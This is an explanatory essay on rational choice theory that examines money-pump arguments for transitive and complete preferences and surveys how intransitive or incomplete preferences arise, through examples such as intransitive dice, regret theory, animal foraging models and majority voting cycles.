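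Rabinowicz takes a milder view. He accepts that nobody could exploit a resolute chooser, but argues that rationality does not require resoluteness, and suggests that the rationality of actions is a local matter, not a global one. This is enough to show that a rational man may fall for the dean's scheme, but to show that a rational man with these preferences must fall for it, Gustafsson also needs resoluteness to be irrational. If resoluteness is merely optional, some people with cyclic preferences can avoid the scheme without acting irrationally. The claim that it is always a mistake to act against one's present preference for the sake of an earlier plan is plausible, but at least as controversial as the claim that preferences should not form cycles.

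The philosopher Arif Ahmed proposed a different defence, called self-regulation. The man should avoid, where he can, any move that may end in an outcome he would have rejected if choosing among all the available plans at once. That rules out paying for A, since he could plan to keep A. Gustafsson's main reply is that the proof by contradiction still applies. He also describes a scheme in which self-regulation does not help, and this scheme is easy to adapt to the three contracts.

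Suppose that the man is about to draw one of the contracts from a hat, each with an equal chance. The dean offers, for $20, to let him keep whatever he draws and to make no more offers. If he refuses, the dean will wait for the draw and then offer to swap his contract for one he prefers, for $40. If his preferences are strong enough, he will accept that second offer whichever contract he has drawn. Refusing therefore gives him an equal chance of each contract, less $40, while paying now gives him the same chances, less $20. He would choose neither if he could plan to keep his draw without paying. Self-regulation can't rule out both, so he pays the $20.

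### Putting the exploitation into the outcome

If the man dislikes being cheated, he could count being cheated as part of the outcome and refuse to pay. Gustafsson considers this dislike irrational, as he did the trader's regret, because the chance to keep A for free is a sunk cost once the man has lost it. At the first offer he still has that chance, but he can predict that he will take B if he refuses, so Gustafsson thinks he should treat A as already lost.

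Many sensible people hate being cheated and would pay to avoid it, so this is a lot to ask a reader to accept. But the dislike doesn't fully protect the man. After refusing the first offer, he no longer risks paying for A, so he follows his ordinary preferences and swaps A for B. The dean makes no money, and the man leaves with $20 more than he would otherwise have had, but his cyclic preferences have still led him to exchange a contract he could have kept for one he likes less.

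### Whether exploitation is only bad luck

Few deans behave like this one, and most people can avoid those who do. A critic may therefore say that the argument shows only that cyclic preferences would be expensive around unusual people, not that they are irrational, since allergies can also be expensive around some people and nobody calls them irrational.

Defenders reply that the loss is only a symptom of irrationality. Levy (2014), in *Money Pumps, Diachronic and Synchronic*, quotes the philosopher David Lewis making this point about Dutch books, which are sets of bets that exploit incoherent degrees of belief. Lewis thought that a person who would accept such bets has contradictory opinions about the value of the same transaction, which is irrational whether or not anyone ever offers the bets. Gustafsson likewise assumes that there is no rational luck, meaning that if certain preferences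 would force a person into irrationality in some possible situation, they are irrational in every situation. He doesn't claim that cyclic preferences are likely to do any harm.

A related objection is that the man does nothing wrong at the first offer. He can't make his later self refuse B and C, so he can't ensure that he keeps A for free, and paying $20 is the best he can do. Gustafsson agrees that paying is sensible given the man's preferences, but he is criticising the preferences themselves. He says the man can't ensure that he keeps A because those preferences form a cycle.

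Rabinowicz discovered a scheme that works against people with foresight, but he still doubts that exploitability must be a proof of irrationality. He supports this doubt by comparing cyclic preferences with violations of Reflection, a principle that ties a person's present beliefs to the beliefs they expect to have later. His doubt seems fair. The fact that someone would pay shows that their preferences are at fault only if we accept the premise about rational luck, and anyone who thinks that preferences can be good enough for the situations people actually face has no reason to accept it.

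If exploitation is a symptom of a fault, it should be possible to describe the fault without mentioning exploitation. Gustafsson tried this in a 2013 paper. Suppose the dean puts all three contracts on the desk and tells the man to take one. Nobody trades or loses money, but whichever contract the man takes, he prefers one of the others.

Levy objects that a person's preferences between three options taken two at a time need not determine what they prefer when all three are available. His first example is Maurice, a character of Broome's, who prefers visiting Rome to mountaineering, mountaineering to staying at home, and staying at home to visiting Rome. Maurice thinks staying at home is cowardly only if the alternative is mountaineering. Offered all three, he can happily go to Rome. Levy then argues that even someone without a reason like Maurice's could treat the choice among three as a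 new problem. Bela, for instance, could compare two flats by his usual rule but take the cheapest whenever there are three or more.

Piper (2014) goes further in *The Money Pump Is Necessarily Diachronic*, arguing that a single choice can't reveal a cycle because the contract the man takes is by definition the one he most prefers. This argument assumes that preferences are only what choices reveal. If preferences are states of mind that exist before the choice, as Gustafsson thinks, the man can take one contract while preferring another.

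Levy's objection is the better of the two, and it shows an advantage of the upfront series. The man compares exactly two outcomes at every stage of that series, so we can show that the dean can exploit him without assuming anything about how he would choose from three. However, the argument again depends on the disputed premise about what he can still reach.

### From cycles to full transitivity

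Preferences can also be intransitive without forming a cycle of strict preference. Imagine a coffee drinker who cares only about taste. She can't taste the difference between one lump of sugar and two, or between two and three, but she can taste the difference between one and three and prefers three. She is indifferent between cups that differ by one lump, so her strict preferences don't form a cycle.

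The argument for full transitivity relies on preferences being complete. Transitivity fails when x is at least as good as y, and y as z, but x is not at least as good as z. If preferences are complete, the person must then strictly prefer z to x. This leaves only three patterns, in which one, two or all three of the preferences are strict. Without completeness, the person may instead have no ranking of x and z. The person then has no strict preference for z over x, so the dean has nothing to charge for. Gustafsson therefore defends completeness first, with a separate money pump. Anyone who rejects that argument can accept that cycles are irrational without accepting full transitivity.

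With completeness in place, he turns the remaining patterns into cycles by adding small costs. Suppose the coffee drinker, who prefers three lumps to one, would still prefer three lumps at 2p to one for free. Any charge should break a tie, and she is indifferent between two lumps and three, so she should prefer two for free to three at 2p. She should still prefer the two lumps at some smaller charge, say 1p. By the same reasoning, she should prefer one lump for free to two at 1p. But she prefers two at 1p to three at 2p, and three at 2p to one for free, so her strict preferences form a cycle.

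The argument's weak point is its assumption that any charge breaks a tie, which is itself a special case of transitivity. Someone might be indifferent between free trips to Austin and Boston, and still be indifferent if the Boston trip cost $1. Gustafsson replies that such indifference behaves like a preferential gap, so the money pump for completeness would apply to it.

His other method uses gambles. Suppose the drinker draws a ball from a bag of three, and its colour determines which cup she gets.

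| | Red | Blue | Green |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | Three lumps | One lump | Two lumps |
| Gamble 2 | One lump | Two lumps | Three lumps |
| Gamble 3 | Two lumps | Three lumps | One lump |

Gamble 1 gives her something better than gamble 2 if the ball is red, and something equally good otherwise. It seems irrational not to prefer a gamble that is sometimes better and never worse. But gamble 2 is better than gamble 3 in the same way if the ball is green, and gamble 3 is better than gamble 1 if it is blue, so her preferences over the gambles form a cycle.

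Mongin (2012), in *The Extended Money Pump Argument*, found that an earlier version of this method does not always work. The drinker may not believe the bag is fair, and if she gives one colour no chance, one of the three strict preferences disappears and there is no cycle. A deeper problem is that her preferences may depend on the event that decides the gamble. Mongin imagines a climber choosing among three Alpine peaks a year ahead, without knowing how fit he will be. If he is very fit, all three will be equally dull, and if he is unfit, all three will be equally horrible. He will prefer the highest to the lowest only if he is moderately fit, and even then he will be indifferent between peaks of similar height. Gambles that depend on his fitness then produce one strict preference and no cycle. Deciding the gambles with a roulette wheel doesn't solve this, because he would still be uncertain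 about his fitness.

Gustafsson's later definition of an outcome covers everything the agent cares about, so it would include the climber's fitness. The climber's preferences would then no longer depend on the event. But someone would have to be able to offer him "the highest peak, in moderate condition" on the spin of a wheel, and it isn't obvious that anyone could. Mongin concludes that the extended argument is valid but limited in scope. The case against cycles of strict preference is therefore considerably stronger than the case for transitivity as a whole.

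### Preference, length and logic

Other philosophers have defended transitivity without any dean. Veit discusses two of these defences, together with the replies that Paul Anand gave in 1993.

Davidson came to think that transitivity is part of what we mean by preference, and compared preference with length. If "longer than" were not transitive, it would be unclear what we were doing when we measured length with numbers. We therefore try to interpret "longer than" so that it is transitive, and Davidson thought we should treat "preferred to" the same way.

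Anand answered with another comparison. In sport, the top team may usually beat the second-placed team and still lose to a much lower team that happens to have the right players against it. "Beats" is a clear relation, and nobody tries to reinterpret the results to make it transitive. Anand wanted to show that Davidson had offered a metaphor and that others were available, but he did not claim that preferences really are like matches.

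Bela's preferences do resemble a set of matches, since one flat beats another by winning on two attributes out of three. We can understand his preferences without making them transitive, so Davidson's claim is too strong if it applies to every case. It is more plausible as a claim about a person's preferences taken together. If almost none of someone's choices fitted any ranking, we might well doubt that they had preferences at all. But that is a rule for interpreting people, and it allows anyone to have a few cyclic preferences.

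Broome treated intransitivity as a logical mistake. The idea is attractive for judgements about what is better. Someone who says that x is taller than y and y is taller than z, but denies that x is taller than z, has contradicted themselves, and "better than" may work in the same way. Anand replied that the argument depends on assuming that preferences stay the same when options are added or removed, and that this assumption isn't a matter of logic.

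Judging that something is better is also different from preferring it. The statement that Bela prefers A to B, B to C and C to A is consistent, because it doesn't both assert and deny the same thing. Piper derives a contradiction from the professor's preferences, concluding that he prefers each contract to the others and the others to it, but only by applying transitivity at every step. Logic alone therefore doesn't show that Bela is inconsistent. It could do so if he also believed that each flat was better than the one he ranked below it, and if "better than" is transitive.

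### From a requirement to a prediction

The money pump is still the most substantial of these arguments, because it shows how intransitive preferences can leave a person worse off by their own standards. But as Blume and Easley warned, even a successful argument about what rationality requires is not evidence that people meet those requirements.

The premise about rational luck strengthens their warning. It lets Gustafsson condemn cyclic preferences without showing that anybody will ever exploit them or that they are costly in practice. But if they are seldom costly, people will rarely notice them and have little incentive to change them. An economist who expects experience to remove cycles needs evidence that people regularly meet situations like the one in the dean's office, and that they then revise their preferences instead of just avoiding such situations.

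## How intransitive preferences arise

Someone who scores each option independently and always prefers the higher score cannot have intransitive preferences. Cycles arise when people compare options with one another in ways that don't reduce to such scores. Some of these methods are rough shortcuts, which a person might drop on noticing that they produce cycles. Others are the best way to achieve a definite goal, so the chooser has no reason to abandon them after experience.

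### Differences too small to notice

Luce (1956) noted in *Semiorders and a Theory of Utility Discrimination* that economists had generally assumed that indifference is transitive. But people cannot tell very similar things apart. Suzuki (2010) retells Luce's example in *Prolegomena to Threshold Utility Maximiser's Preference Logic*. A man prefers coffee with one cube of sugar to coffee with five. An experimenter prepares 401 cups, the first with one cube and each later cup with a hundredth of a cube more than the one before, so the last has five. The man is indifferent between any two neighbouring cups. If indifference were transitive, he would also be indifferent between the first and the last.

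Luce's *semiorder* describes this man by adding a threshold, δ, to the utility function. He strictly prefers x to y exactly when u(x) > u(y) + δ, and he is indifferent when the utilities differ by δ or less. His strict preferences are still transitive, because two gaps larger than δ add up to a gap larger than 2δ. Dana Scott and Patrick Suppes proved that, on a finite set of options, a chooser's strict preferences have this form if and only if they meet three conditions.

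- The chooser does not strictly prefer any option to itself.
- If the chooser prefers w to x and y to z, they also prefer w to z or y to x.
- If the chooser prefers w to x and x to y, then for every option z they prefer w to z or z to y.

A threshold implies the last two because each starts with two gaps that together exceed 2δ and divides the same total into two other gaps. At least one of those must exceed δ.

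A person with a semiorder has a clear goal but pursues it imprecisely. The coffee drinker who prefers three lumps to one but can't taste a difference of a single lump can't tell two lumps from three directly. But she can tell that three lumps are better than one, and she can't tell that two are, so three must have a higher utility than two. As long as she picks an unbeaten cup, its utility is never more than δ below that of the best cup on the menu. A long series of small changes can do more harm. Somebody could replace the cup of Luce's coffee drinker with the next sweeter one 400 times, and he would end up with five cubes without ever having objected.

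Semiorders allow no cycles of strict preference, but a second criterion can create one. Suppose the woman who likes three lumps would also like to eat less sugar, but considers this only when two cups taste the same to her. Cups that differ by one lump do taste the same to her, so she prefers one lump to two, and two to three. But she can taste the difference between one lump and three, and she prefers three.

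She could break the cycle by using the indirect evidence that three lumps taste better than two. But it isn't obvious that she should, since she would be giving up a real benefit to her health for a difference she will never taste. She has a clear preference between any two of the cups, but her rule doesn't determine which to choose from all three.

### Ignoring small gaps in a test score

The coffee drinker's rule is a *lexicographic semiorder*. Someone following such a rule chooses by the most important criterion unless the difference is small, in which case they turn to the next one. People can adopt a rule like this deliberately. For example, an employer who thinks test scores are unreliable might prefer the applicant with the higher score if the gap exceeds 10 points, and otherwise the one with more experience.

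| Applicant | Test score | Experience |
|---|---|---|
| A | 124 | 1 year |
| B | 117 | 2 years |
| C | 110 | 3 years |

She prefers B to A because B has more experience and scores only 7 points lower. She prefers C to B for the same reason. But A's score is 14 points higher than C's, so she prefers A to C.

The cycle depends on how the threshold compares with the gaps between the applicants' scores. If she ignored only gaps smaller than 7 points, she would rank the three by score. If she also ignored gaps of 14 points, she would rank them by experience. *Testing transitivity of preferences using linked designs* works out the same pattern for gambles that each give an equal chance of a higher and a lower prize.

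| Gamble | Higher prize | Lower prize |
|---|---|---|
| A | $84 | $24 |
| B | $88 | $20 |
| C | $92 | $16 |
| D | $96 | $12 |
| E | $100 | $8 |

The priority heuristic, a psychological model, predicts that people will decide by the lower prize if the lower prizes differ by at least $10. Otherwise, since the probabilities are equal, they will decide by the higher prize. The lower prizes of neighbouring gambles differ by only $4, so the model predicts that people will prefer E to D, D to C, C to B and B to A. But the lower prizes of A and E differ by $16, so it predicts that people will prefer A to E. Any threshold above $4 and no higher than $16 would produce some violation of transitivity. The psychologist Amos Tversky reported in 1969 that some people do choose between gambles in this way. However, Birnbaum and Gutierrez (2007), in *Testing for intransitivity of preferences predicted by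 a lexicographic semi-order*, explain that his statistical analysis left the finding open to dispute.

The employer's rule doesn't determine whom to hire when all three apply. A natural extension is to reject anyone more than 10 points behind the top score and then hire the most experienced applicant who remains. This rules out C, so B gets the job. If A withdraws, however, C is within 10 points of the new top score and gets the job instead. B loses the job because A withdrew, even though A would not have been hired. This violates Chernoff's condition.

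She has a clear goal, to hire the best worker, but her rule is an imperfect way to achieve it. A gap of 7 points is weak evidence of ability, and she ignores it. She could avoid the cycle by deciding how many points a year of experience is worth and adding them to each score. If she chose fewer than 7 points a year, she would rank A first and C last, and if she chose more than 7, she would reverse the order. With the rule, she doesn't have to make that decision, which may help her a good deal if she has no idea whether the right figure is above or below 7.

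In the employer's rule, a single gap of 14 points counts for more than two gaps of 7. Baumann (2005), in *Theory Choice and the Intransitivity of 'Is a Better Theory Than'*, argues that scientists can face a related problem when they compare theories, because "is a better theory than" may fail to be transitive whenever there are at least two independent criteria and at least one is nonlinear in a certain sense.

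### Counting criteria

Bela, the tenant who prefers whichever flat is better on at least two of three attributes, ignores the size of the differences. In 1954 the mathematician Kenneth May looked for preferences like Bela's by asking 62 college students to choose between hypothetical marriage partners, two at a time.

| Partner | Intelligence | Looks | Wealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | Very intelligent | Plain | Well off |
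| y | Intelligent | Very good looking | Poor |
| z | Fairly intelligent | Good looking | Rich |

Partner x beats y on intelligence and wealth, y beats z on intelligence and looks, and z beats x on looks and wealth. Seventeen of the students preferred x to y, y to z and z to x.

All 17 cycles in May's experiment ran in the direction that counting criteria predicts, which is hard to put down to chance. The number of cycles alone is weak evidence, because three choices can turn out in eight ways, two of which are cycles, so 62 students tossing coins would produce about 15 or 16. But those cycles would run in each direction about equally often. The other 45 students made transitive choices, so most people in the experiment either weighed the attributes differently or cared much more about one of them.

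Nurmi's *Making sense of intransitivity, incompleteness and discontinuity of preferences* gives the same kind of example with three universities, compared on research, teaching and external impact. He argues that such preferences can be reasonable if the criteria are of roughly equal importance. Counting is a sensible way to use rankings when nothing else is known. A chooser who has only three league tables can't tell whether first place in research is far ahead of second or barely ahead.

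Bela doesn't have that excuse because he has the actual figures. By his rule, he would accept two extra hours of travel a day to save £1 a month and gain one square metre. His aim is also harder to identify than the employer's. He wants a flat that is cheap, convenient and spacious, but counting wins doesn't determine how much of one goal he would give up for another. He may have worked out his preferences between pairs of flats without having worked out what he wants overall.

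### When the aim is to beat a rival

Cycles can also arise when a person has just one goal and no uncertainty about it. Suppose a gambler wants to roll a higher number than her opponent, and each rolls one of three dice. Each number appears on two faces.

| Die | Numbers | Average roll |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2, 4, 9 | 5 |
| B | 1, 6, 8 | 5 |
| C | 3, 5, 7 | 5 |

When A meets B, there are nine equally likely pairs of numbers. A's 9 beats all three of B's numbers, and its 4 and 2 each beat only the 1, so A wins with probability 5/9. B beats C with the same probability, because its 8 beats all three of C's numbers and its 6 beats two. C also beats A with probability 5/9, because its 7 and 5 each beat two of A's numbers and its 3 beats one.

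When only two dice are in play, the gambler therefore prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. She has no ordering of the dice because each die's chance of winning depends on which die it is rolled against. If she knew that her opponent would roll B, she could order all the dice by their chance of beating B. If she earned a pound for every point she rolled, she would earn the same on average with any of them.

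Changing the game can also give her an ordering. If three people roll the three dice together and the highest number wins, A and B each win 10 times in 27, and C wins 7 times. C is now the worst choice, though it still beats A when only those two are rolled. This supports Levy's objection that preferences between pairs of options need not determine which of three to choose.

A dealer could try to pump money from the gambler by offering to play with A while she holds B. She would pay to swap. Once she had A, he could replace B with C, and she would pay to swap again. But each payment improves her chances in the current game, and she loses money only because the dealer keeps changing the game before anyone rolls. If she knew he would do this, she would wait to pay for a swap until he had finished changing dice.

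Such dice are an example of the *Steinhaus–Trybula paradox*, in which one gamble is more likely than not to give a higher number than a second, the second than a third, and the third than the first. Butler and Pogrebna (2018), in *Predictably intransitive preferences*, designed pairs of lotteries around this paradox and looked for cycles in people's choices. According to *Contextuality in Collective Intelligence*, they concluded that the cycles they found came from intransitive preferences rather than from transitive preferences applied carelessly. But the gambler's excuse doesn't carry over to lotteries, because somebody who chooses a lottery keeps the money it pays and has no opponent to beat. It is less clear why they should care which lottery is likelier to pay more instead of how much each is likely to pay.

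### Regret

A person may care about the lottery they rejected because its result could be painful to learn. In 1982, the economists Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden published *regret theory*, in which the value of an outcome depends partly on what the person would have got by choosing differently. To compare two gambles, the person works out how much better or worse off the first would leave them than the second in each possible event, and converts this difference into an advantage or a disadvantage. They then weight these by the probabilities of the events and add them up.

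If the advantage were always proportional to the difference, this would be equivalent to scoring each gamble separately, and no cycle could arise. Loomes and Sugden let large differences count more than proportionally, because missing a large prize may be more than twice as painful as missing a prize half as large.

Suppose a man will draw a ball from a bag containing one red, one blue and one green ball, and must choose between gambles on its colour.

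| Gamble | Red | Blue | Green |
|---|---|---|---|
| F | £20 | £10 | £0 |
| G | £10 | £0 | £20 |
| H | £0 | £20 | £10 |

Let a difference of £10 count as 1 and a difference of £20 count as 4. Compared with G, F leaves him £10 better off if the ball is red, £10 better off if it is blue, and £20 worse off if it is green. The total is 1 + 1 − 4 = −2, so he prefers G. By the same calculation, he prefers H to G and F to H, so his preferences form a cycle.

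All three gambles give an equal chance of £20, £10 and nothing, so a person who cared only about the money and its probabilities would be indifferent among them. A person who preferred whichever of two gambles was more likely to pay more would prefer F to G, G to H and H to F. This is also a cycle, but it runs in the opposite direction. The direction of a cycle can therefore be evidence about what caused it.

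The man wants money and wants to avoid regret, and both aims are easy to understand. An analyst could remove the cycle by treating "£10 when I could have had £20" and "£10 when I could have had nothing" as different outcomes, provided the man cares about the difference.

An analyst can test this explanation by making each gamble depend on a separate draw from a separate bag. A win on one gamble would then no longer go with a particular result on another, so the advantages and disadvantages would cancel exactly and the man should become indifferent among the three. If he kept the same cycle of preferences, regret of this kind would not explain it.

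When all three gambles are available, he could compare what he gets with the best he could have got. The best is always £20, and each gamble pays £10 less than that on one colour and £20 less on another. He then has no reason to prefer one gamble to another, so he can take any of them despite the cycle.

### The best rule for an uncertain future

Biologists have found intransitive choices in models where the chooser only maximises its chance of survival. In Houston, McNamara and Steer's *Violations of transitivity under fitness maximization* (2007), an animal trying to survive the winter chooses between three ways of foraging. All three provide the same amount of food when they succeed, but they differ in the chance of success and the risk from predators. The best choice depends on the animal's energy reserves, and Veit reports that the best strategy contains intransitive choices over a range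 of intermediate reserves.

Houston and colleagues attribute the cycles to the effect an option has on the future even when the animal doesn't choose it now. Its presence can act as insurance against a run of bad luck. This effect can produce a cycle even in a much simpler case with only two days.

Suppose an animal has enough reserves to survive one day without food but not two. Once it has eaten, it can hide in safety until the danger has passed. Each way of foraging has three possible results.

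| Way of foraging | Finds food | Finds nothing | Killed by a predator |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | 70% | 0% |
| B | 50% | 40% | 10% |
| C | 80% | 5% | 15% |

The same two of the three options are available today and tomorrow. If the animal finds nothing today, it must eat tomorrow to survive, so it will then choose the option more likely to provide food. For instance, if A and B are available and the animal starts with A, it has a 30% chance of eating today and a 70% chance of having to rely on B tomorrow. B has a 50% chance of providing food, so the animal's chance of survival is 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.50, or 65%.

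| Available on both days | Chance of survival if it starts with the safer | Chance of survival if it starts with the riskier | Best choice today |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 65% with A | 70% with B | B |
| B and C | 82% with B | 84% with C | C |
| A and C | 86% with A | 84% with C | A |

So the animal should choose B over A, C over B and A over C. When C is available, it can start with A, because C will probably provide food tomorrow if A fails. B is a much less reliable fallback, so when only A and B are available, the animal does better to take some risk at once by choosing B.

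The cycle disappears if the animal has either more or less food in reserve. An animal that needs no food for two days should only try to avoid predators, so it would rank A above B and B above C. An animal that must eat today should maximise its chance of finding food, so it would rank C above B and B above A.

An observer who knew only which option the animal chose from each pair might call it irrational. But if the animal followed any fixed ordering of A, B and C, it would make the worse choice from at least one pair and be less likely to survive. The money pump shows that cyclic preferences can leave a chooser worse off, but this animal would be worse off without its cycle. This doesn't undermine the case against cycles among fully described options. The chances of survival rank the animal's plans, from starting with A when C is available (86%) down to starting with A when only B is available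 (65%), but they don't rank A, B and C by themselves.

Time can have a similar effect. The University of Bristol's *Inconsistent preferences can be preferred by natural selection* describes a later model by McNamara, Pete Trimmer and Houston. In this model, an animal may prefer an orange to a banana and a banana to an apple, but we can't infer from this which it should choose between an orange and an apple. Each fruit takes a different time to handle, and the animal can't take another while it is busy with one. The article compares this with a small property developer who buys, renovates and sells one house at a time. The developer may prefer house B to house A when only those two are for sale, but a third house can make it best to buy A, because the renovations take different amounts of time. The goal in these cases is clear, but it applies to a whole sequence of choices, so an observer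 who looks at one choice at a time will miss it.

### Committees, firms and states

Economists often treat a firm as a single agent, and some political scientists treat states the same way. Veit considers this useful in many cases involving companies. But a group that decides by voting can have cyclic preferences even if each member's preferences are ordered. The Marquis de Condorcet described this problem in 1785.

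Suppose three ministers have to decide whether to cut the defence budget, keep it as it is, or raise it.

| Minister | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | Cut | Keep | Raise |
| Ben | Keep | Raise | Cut |
| Cem | Raise | Cut | Keep |

Of three ministers, Ada and Cem would rather cut the budget than keep it, Ada and Ben would rather keep it than raise it, and Ben and Cem would rather raise it than cut it. The majority's preferences therefore form a cycle, for the same reason that Bela's preferences among flats do, with ministers in place of attributes.

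Every minister has a clear goal, but the government as a whole doesn't have one that covers these three budgets. Its choice depends on the order of the votes. If the ministers first choose between cutting and keeping, cutting wins and then loses to raising. If they first choose between keeping and raising, keeping wins and then loses to cutting. The budget introduced last wins, so a chair who knows the ministers' preferences can get any of the three results. A foreign observer might mistake a change in the agenda for a change in the government's aims.

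Preferences can also look intransitive when researchers pool the choices of many individuals, since a population may show a cycle that no member has. *Irrational behavior in C. elegans arises from asymmetric modulatory effects within single sensory neurons* describes an experiment in which roundworms preferred the smell of trimethylthiazole to that of isoamyl alcohol, and isoamyl alcohol to diacetyl, but preferred diacetyl to trimethylthiazole. The researchers report that differences between the orderings of individual worms did not explain this cycle.

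Majority voting doesn't always produce cycles. Cem's preferences are unusual because he likes both extremes better than the compromise. He may think a half-funded army is a waste of money. Suppose instead that he ranks raising first, keeping second and cutting third. Ben and Cem then vote for keeping over cutting, Ada and Ben for keeping over raising, and Ben and Cem for raising over cutting. The government now has an ordering, with keeping first and cutting last.

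The ministers' preferences have become *single-peaked*. We can order the options in a line, here from the smallest budget to the largest, so that each minister has one favourite and likes the options less the further they are from it on either side. The economist Duncan Black showed in the 1940s that majority rule produces no cycles when preferences are single-peaked. The proof is short if the number of voters is odd and none of them is indifferent between any two options.

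1. Take any three options, and call the one in the middle of the line M and the other two L and R. No member with single-peaked preferences ranks M last of the three.
2. Suppose that the majority preferences form a cycle. One of the outer options must then beat M. Let it be L, so that L beats M, M beats R and R beats L.
3. Everyone who prefers L to M must rank R last, because they do not rank M last and they rank L above it. They therefore prefer L to R.
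4. But these people are a majority, so L beats R. This contradicts the supposition that R beats L. The same argument works if R is the option that beats M.

With no ties, a longer cycle would always contain a cycle of three, so the proof rules out longer ones too.

Single-peaked preferences are plausible when a group is choosing how much to spend or how high to set a tax, but much less so when it is deciding who gets what. Suppose the same ministers must divide £100 million among their three departments, and each wants as much as possible for their own.

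| Plan | Ada's department | Ben's department | Cem's department |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | £60 million | £40 million | £0 |
| Y | £0 | £60 million | £40 million |
| Z | £40 million | £0 | £60 million |

Ben and Cem prefer Y to X, Ada and Cem prefer Z to Y, and Ada and Ben prefer X to Z. Each plan is some minister's last choice, so no arrangement of the plans along a line makes all the ministers' preferences single-peaked. An analyst who wants to treat a government as one agent therefore has to ask what sort of decision it is making, and also who makes it. If the prime minister can overrule the others, the government's preference ordering is the prime minister's, just as the ordering of a firm run by a single owner is the owner's.

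The ministers could also rule out cycles by agreeing that the group prefers one option to another only when all three of them do. Since each minister's own preferences are transitive, the group's strict preferences would be too. But the ministers disagree about every pair of plans, and about every pair of the original defence budgets, so the government would have a preferential gap between the options in each pair.

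## Completeness: indifference, indecision and options that cannot be compared

A government whose ministers act only when they all agree has no ranking of the budgets they disagree about. One person can be in the same position when her own aims conflict. Clara, the tenant who wants a low rent and a short journey but has no way to trade one off against the other, doesn't rank flat A (£800 a month, 40 minutes) against flat B (£900, 20 minutes). This violates completeness, which the mathematician Robert Aumann in 1962 called perhaps the most questionable axiom of utility theory, because he found it hard to accept even as an ideal.

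The axiom doesn't require anyone to have compared every pair of options. *Money-Pump Arguments* likens a person with complete preferences to a calculator, which doesn't store the sum of every pair of numbers but can work out any sum when asked. A tenant who has never thought about two flats may still have complete preferences if she would rank them once she did. Clara's preferences are incomplete because she has thought about A and B and still has no ranking.

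### A £10 cut in the rent

Anna, who counts each minute of travel as equivalent to £5 a month, is indifferent between the same two flats. If we ask Anna and Clara to choose between A and B, both may shrug. We can tell them apart by supposing that the landlord cuts the rent of A from £800 to £790. Both women prefer A at the lower rent, but only Anna now prefers it to B, because A costs her the equivalent of £990 against £1,000 for B. Clara still has no ranking of the two flats, because A is still cheaper and further away.

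Philosophers call a small bonus like this a *sweetening*, and a small loss a *souring*. The test works because transitivity implies that someone who prefers the sweetened A to A, and is indifferent between A and B, also prefers the sweetened A to B. If she doesn't, she was not indifferent between A and B.

Without a test of this kind, the distinction would have little practical content. Gustafsson points out that if we relabelled every tie in a person's complete preferences as a gap, their behaviour would not have to change. He therefore stipulates that a preferential gap remains after at least some small bonus or loss, though it need not remain after a large one. Clara's gap would remain however much the rent of A was cut, as long as the journey stayed longer, but most tenants would prefer A if the rent were low enough.

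### Two careers and a pay rise

The test is the basis of the *small-improvement argument*, which is meant to show that a rational person can have gaps in their preferences. The usual example, which *Money Pumps, Incompleteness, and Indeterminacy* (Gustafsson 2016) also discusses, compares a career as a clarinettist with one in law. Suppose a student, Dora, has to choose between them.

1. She does not prefer law to the clarinet.
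2. She does not prefer the clarinet to law.
3. She prefers law with an extra £50 a week to law without it.
4. She does not prefer law with the extra £50 to the clarinet.
5. If she were indifferent between law and the clarinet, then by transitivity premise 3 would make her prefer the better-paid law career to the clarinet.

Premises 4 and 5 imply that Dora isn't indifferent between law and the clarinet. Since she prefers neither, she has a preferential gap. She seems sensible, so rationality doesn't seem to require completeness.

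One reply is that Dora does have a preference but hasn't discovered it, because she is young and can't know how either life would turn out. But uncertainty about the future isn't enough to defend completeness, because the theory also requires her to rank uncertain prospects. For the reply to work, she must have a ranking of those prospects and not know what it is. That is possible with careers but much less plausible with simple tastes. The philosopher Ruth Chang gives the example of someone who has just tasted a cup of coffee and a cup of tea, and who finds that neither is better and that they aren't equally good. Making the tea slightly more fragrant need not make her prefer it to the coffee, and it is hard to say what fact about her own taste she is missing.

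Another reply is that "prefers" is vague, as "bald" is. Several full rankings may be acceptable ways to make Dora's preferences precise, with no fact about which one is hers. The premises then can't all be true, because every full ranking that respects premises 3 and 5 makes one of the others false. Premise 1 is false if the ranking puts law above the clarinet, premise 2 is false if it puts the clarinet above law, and premise 4 is false if it ties them. Each premise looks acceptable because it is true on some ranking.

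Whether Dora's preferences are vague or have gaps makes little difference to predicting what she will do, since on either view she may choose either option and £50 may not change her mind. It matters more to the case for transitivity. The money pump for transitivity fails if rational preferences may be incomplete, but Gustafsson argues that it works if they must be complete and may be indeterminate. Roughly, this is because however a person's vague preferences are made precise, they include one that an exploiter could charge the person to satisfy.

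Chang accepts that neither career is better and that they are not equally good, but she thinks they can still be compared. Her argument starts with a clarinettist so bad that she lives on coins dropped in a railway station. A career in law is clearly better than this clarinettist's, but hers could be improved in tiny steps until it matches the one Dora is considering. Chang thinks that one tiny improvement can't make two comparable options incomparable, so law and the good clarinet career must be comparable too. She concludes that they stand in a fourth relation, which she calls *parity*.

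The argument has the same form as the ancient puzzle in which removing one grain never turns a heap of sand into something else. A defender of gaps can say that comparability ends at some point, even if nobody can say where. In any case, parity doesn't restore completeness as economists define it. If two careers are on a par, neither is at least as good as the other, so no utility function can represent the comparison. Chang's view matters more to someone asking whether Dora can have a reason for her choice.

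### Giving up transitivity instead

Premise 5 relies on transitivity, and a critic could keep completeness and reject transitivity instead. In *The Argument From Small Improvement is a Red Herring*, Raleigh assumes completeness and derives a failure of transitivity. If Dora's preferences are complete, premises 1 and 2 make her indifferent between law and the clarinet. She also either is indifferent between the clarinet and the better-paid law career or prefers the clarinet to it. Because she prefers the better-paid law career to the original one, transitivity fails in both cases. Raleigh concludes that the argument can't establish gaps unless we have a separate reason to trust transitivity more than completeness.

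The coffee drinker who cares only about taste fits his version. She prefers three lumps of sugar to one, but has no preference between either and two. The sweetening test would indicate a gap in her preferences, when in fact she just can't taste a difference of one lump.

*Partially rational preferences under ambiguity* (Nakamura and Yanagita, 2025) compares two rules for acting on uncertain beliefs that show how closely the readings match. Both rules apply to a person who has several probabilities in mind. Under Truman Bewley's rule, the person counts one prospect as at least as good as another only if it does at least as well on every one of those probabilities. Under Ehud Lehrer and Roee Teper's rule, doing at least as well on one of them is enough.

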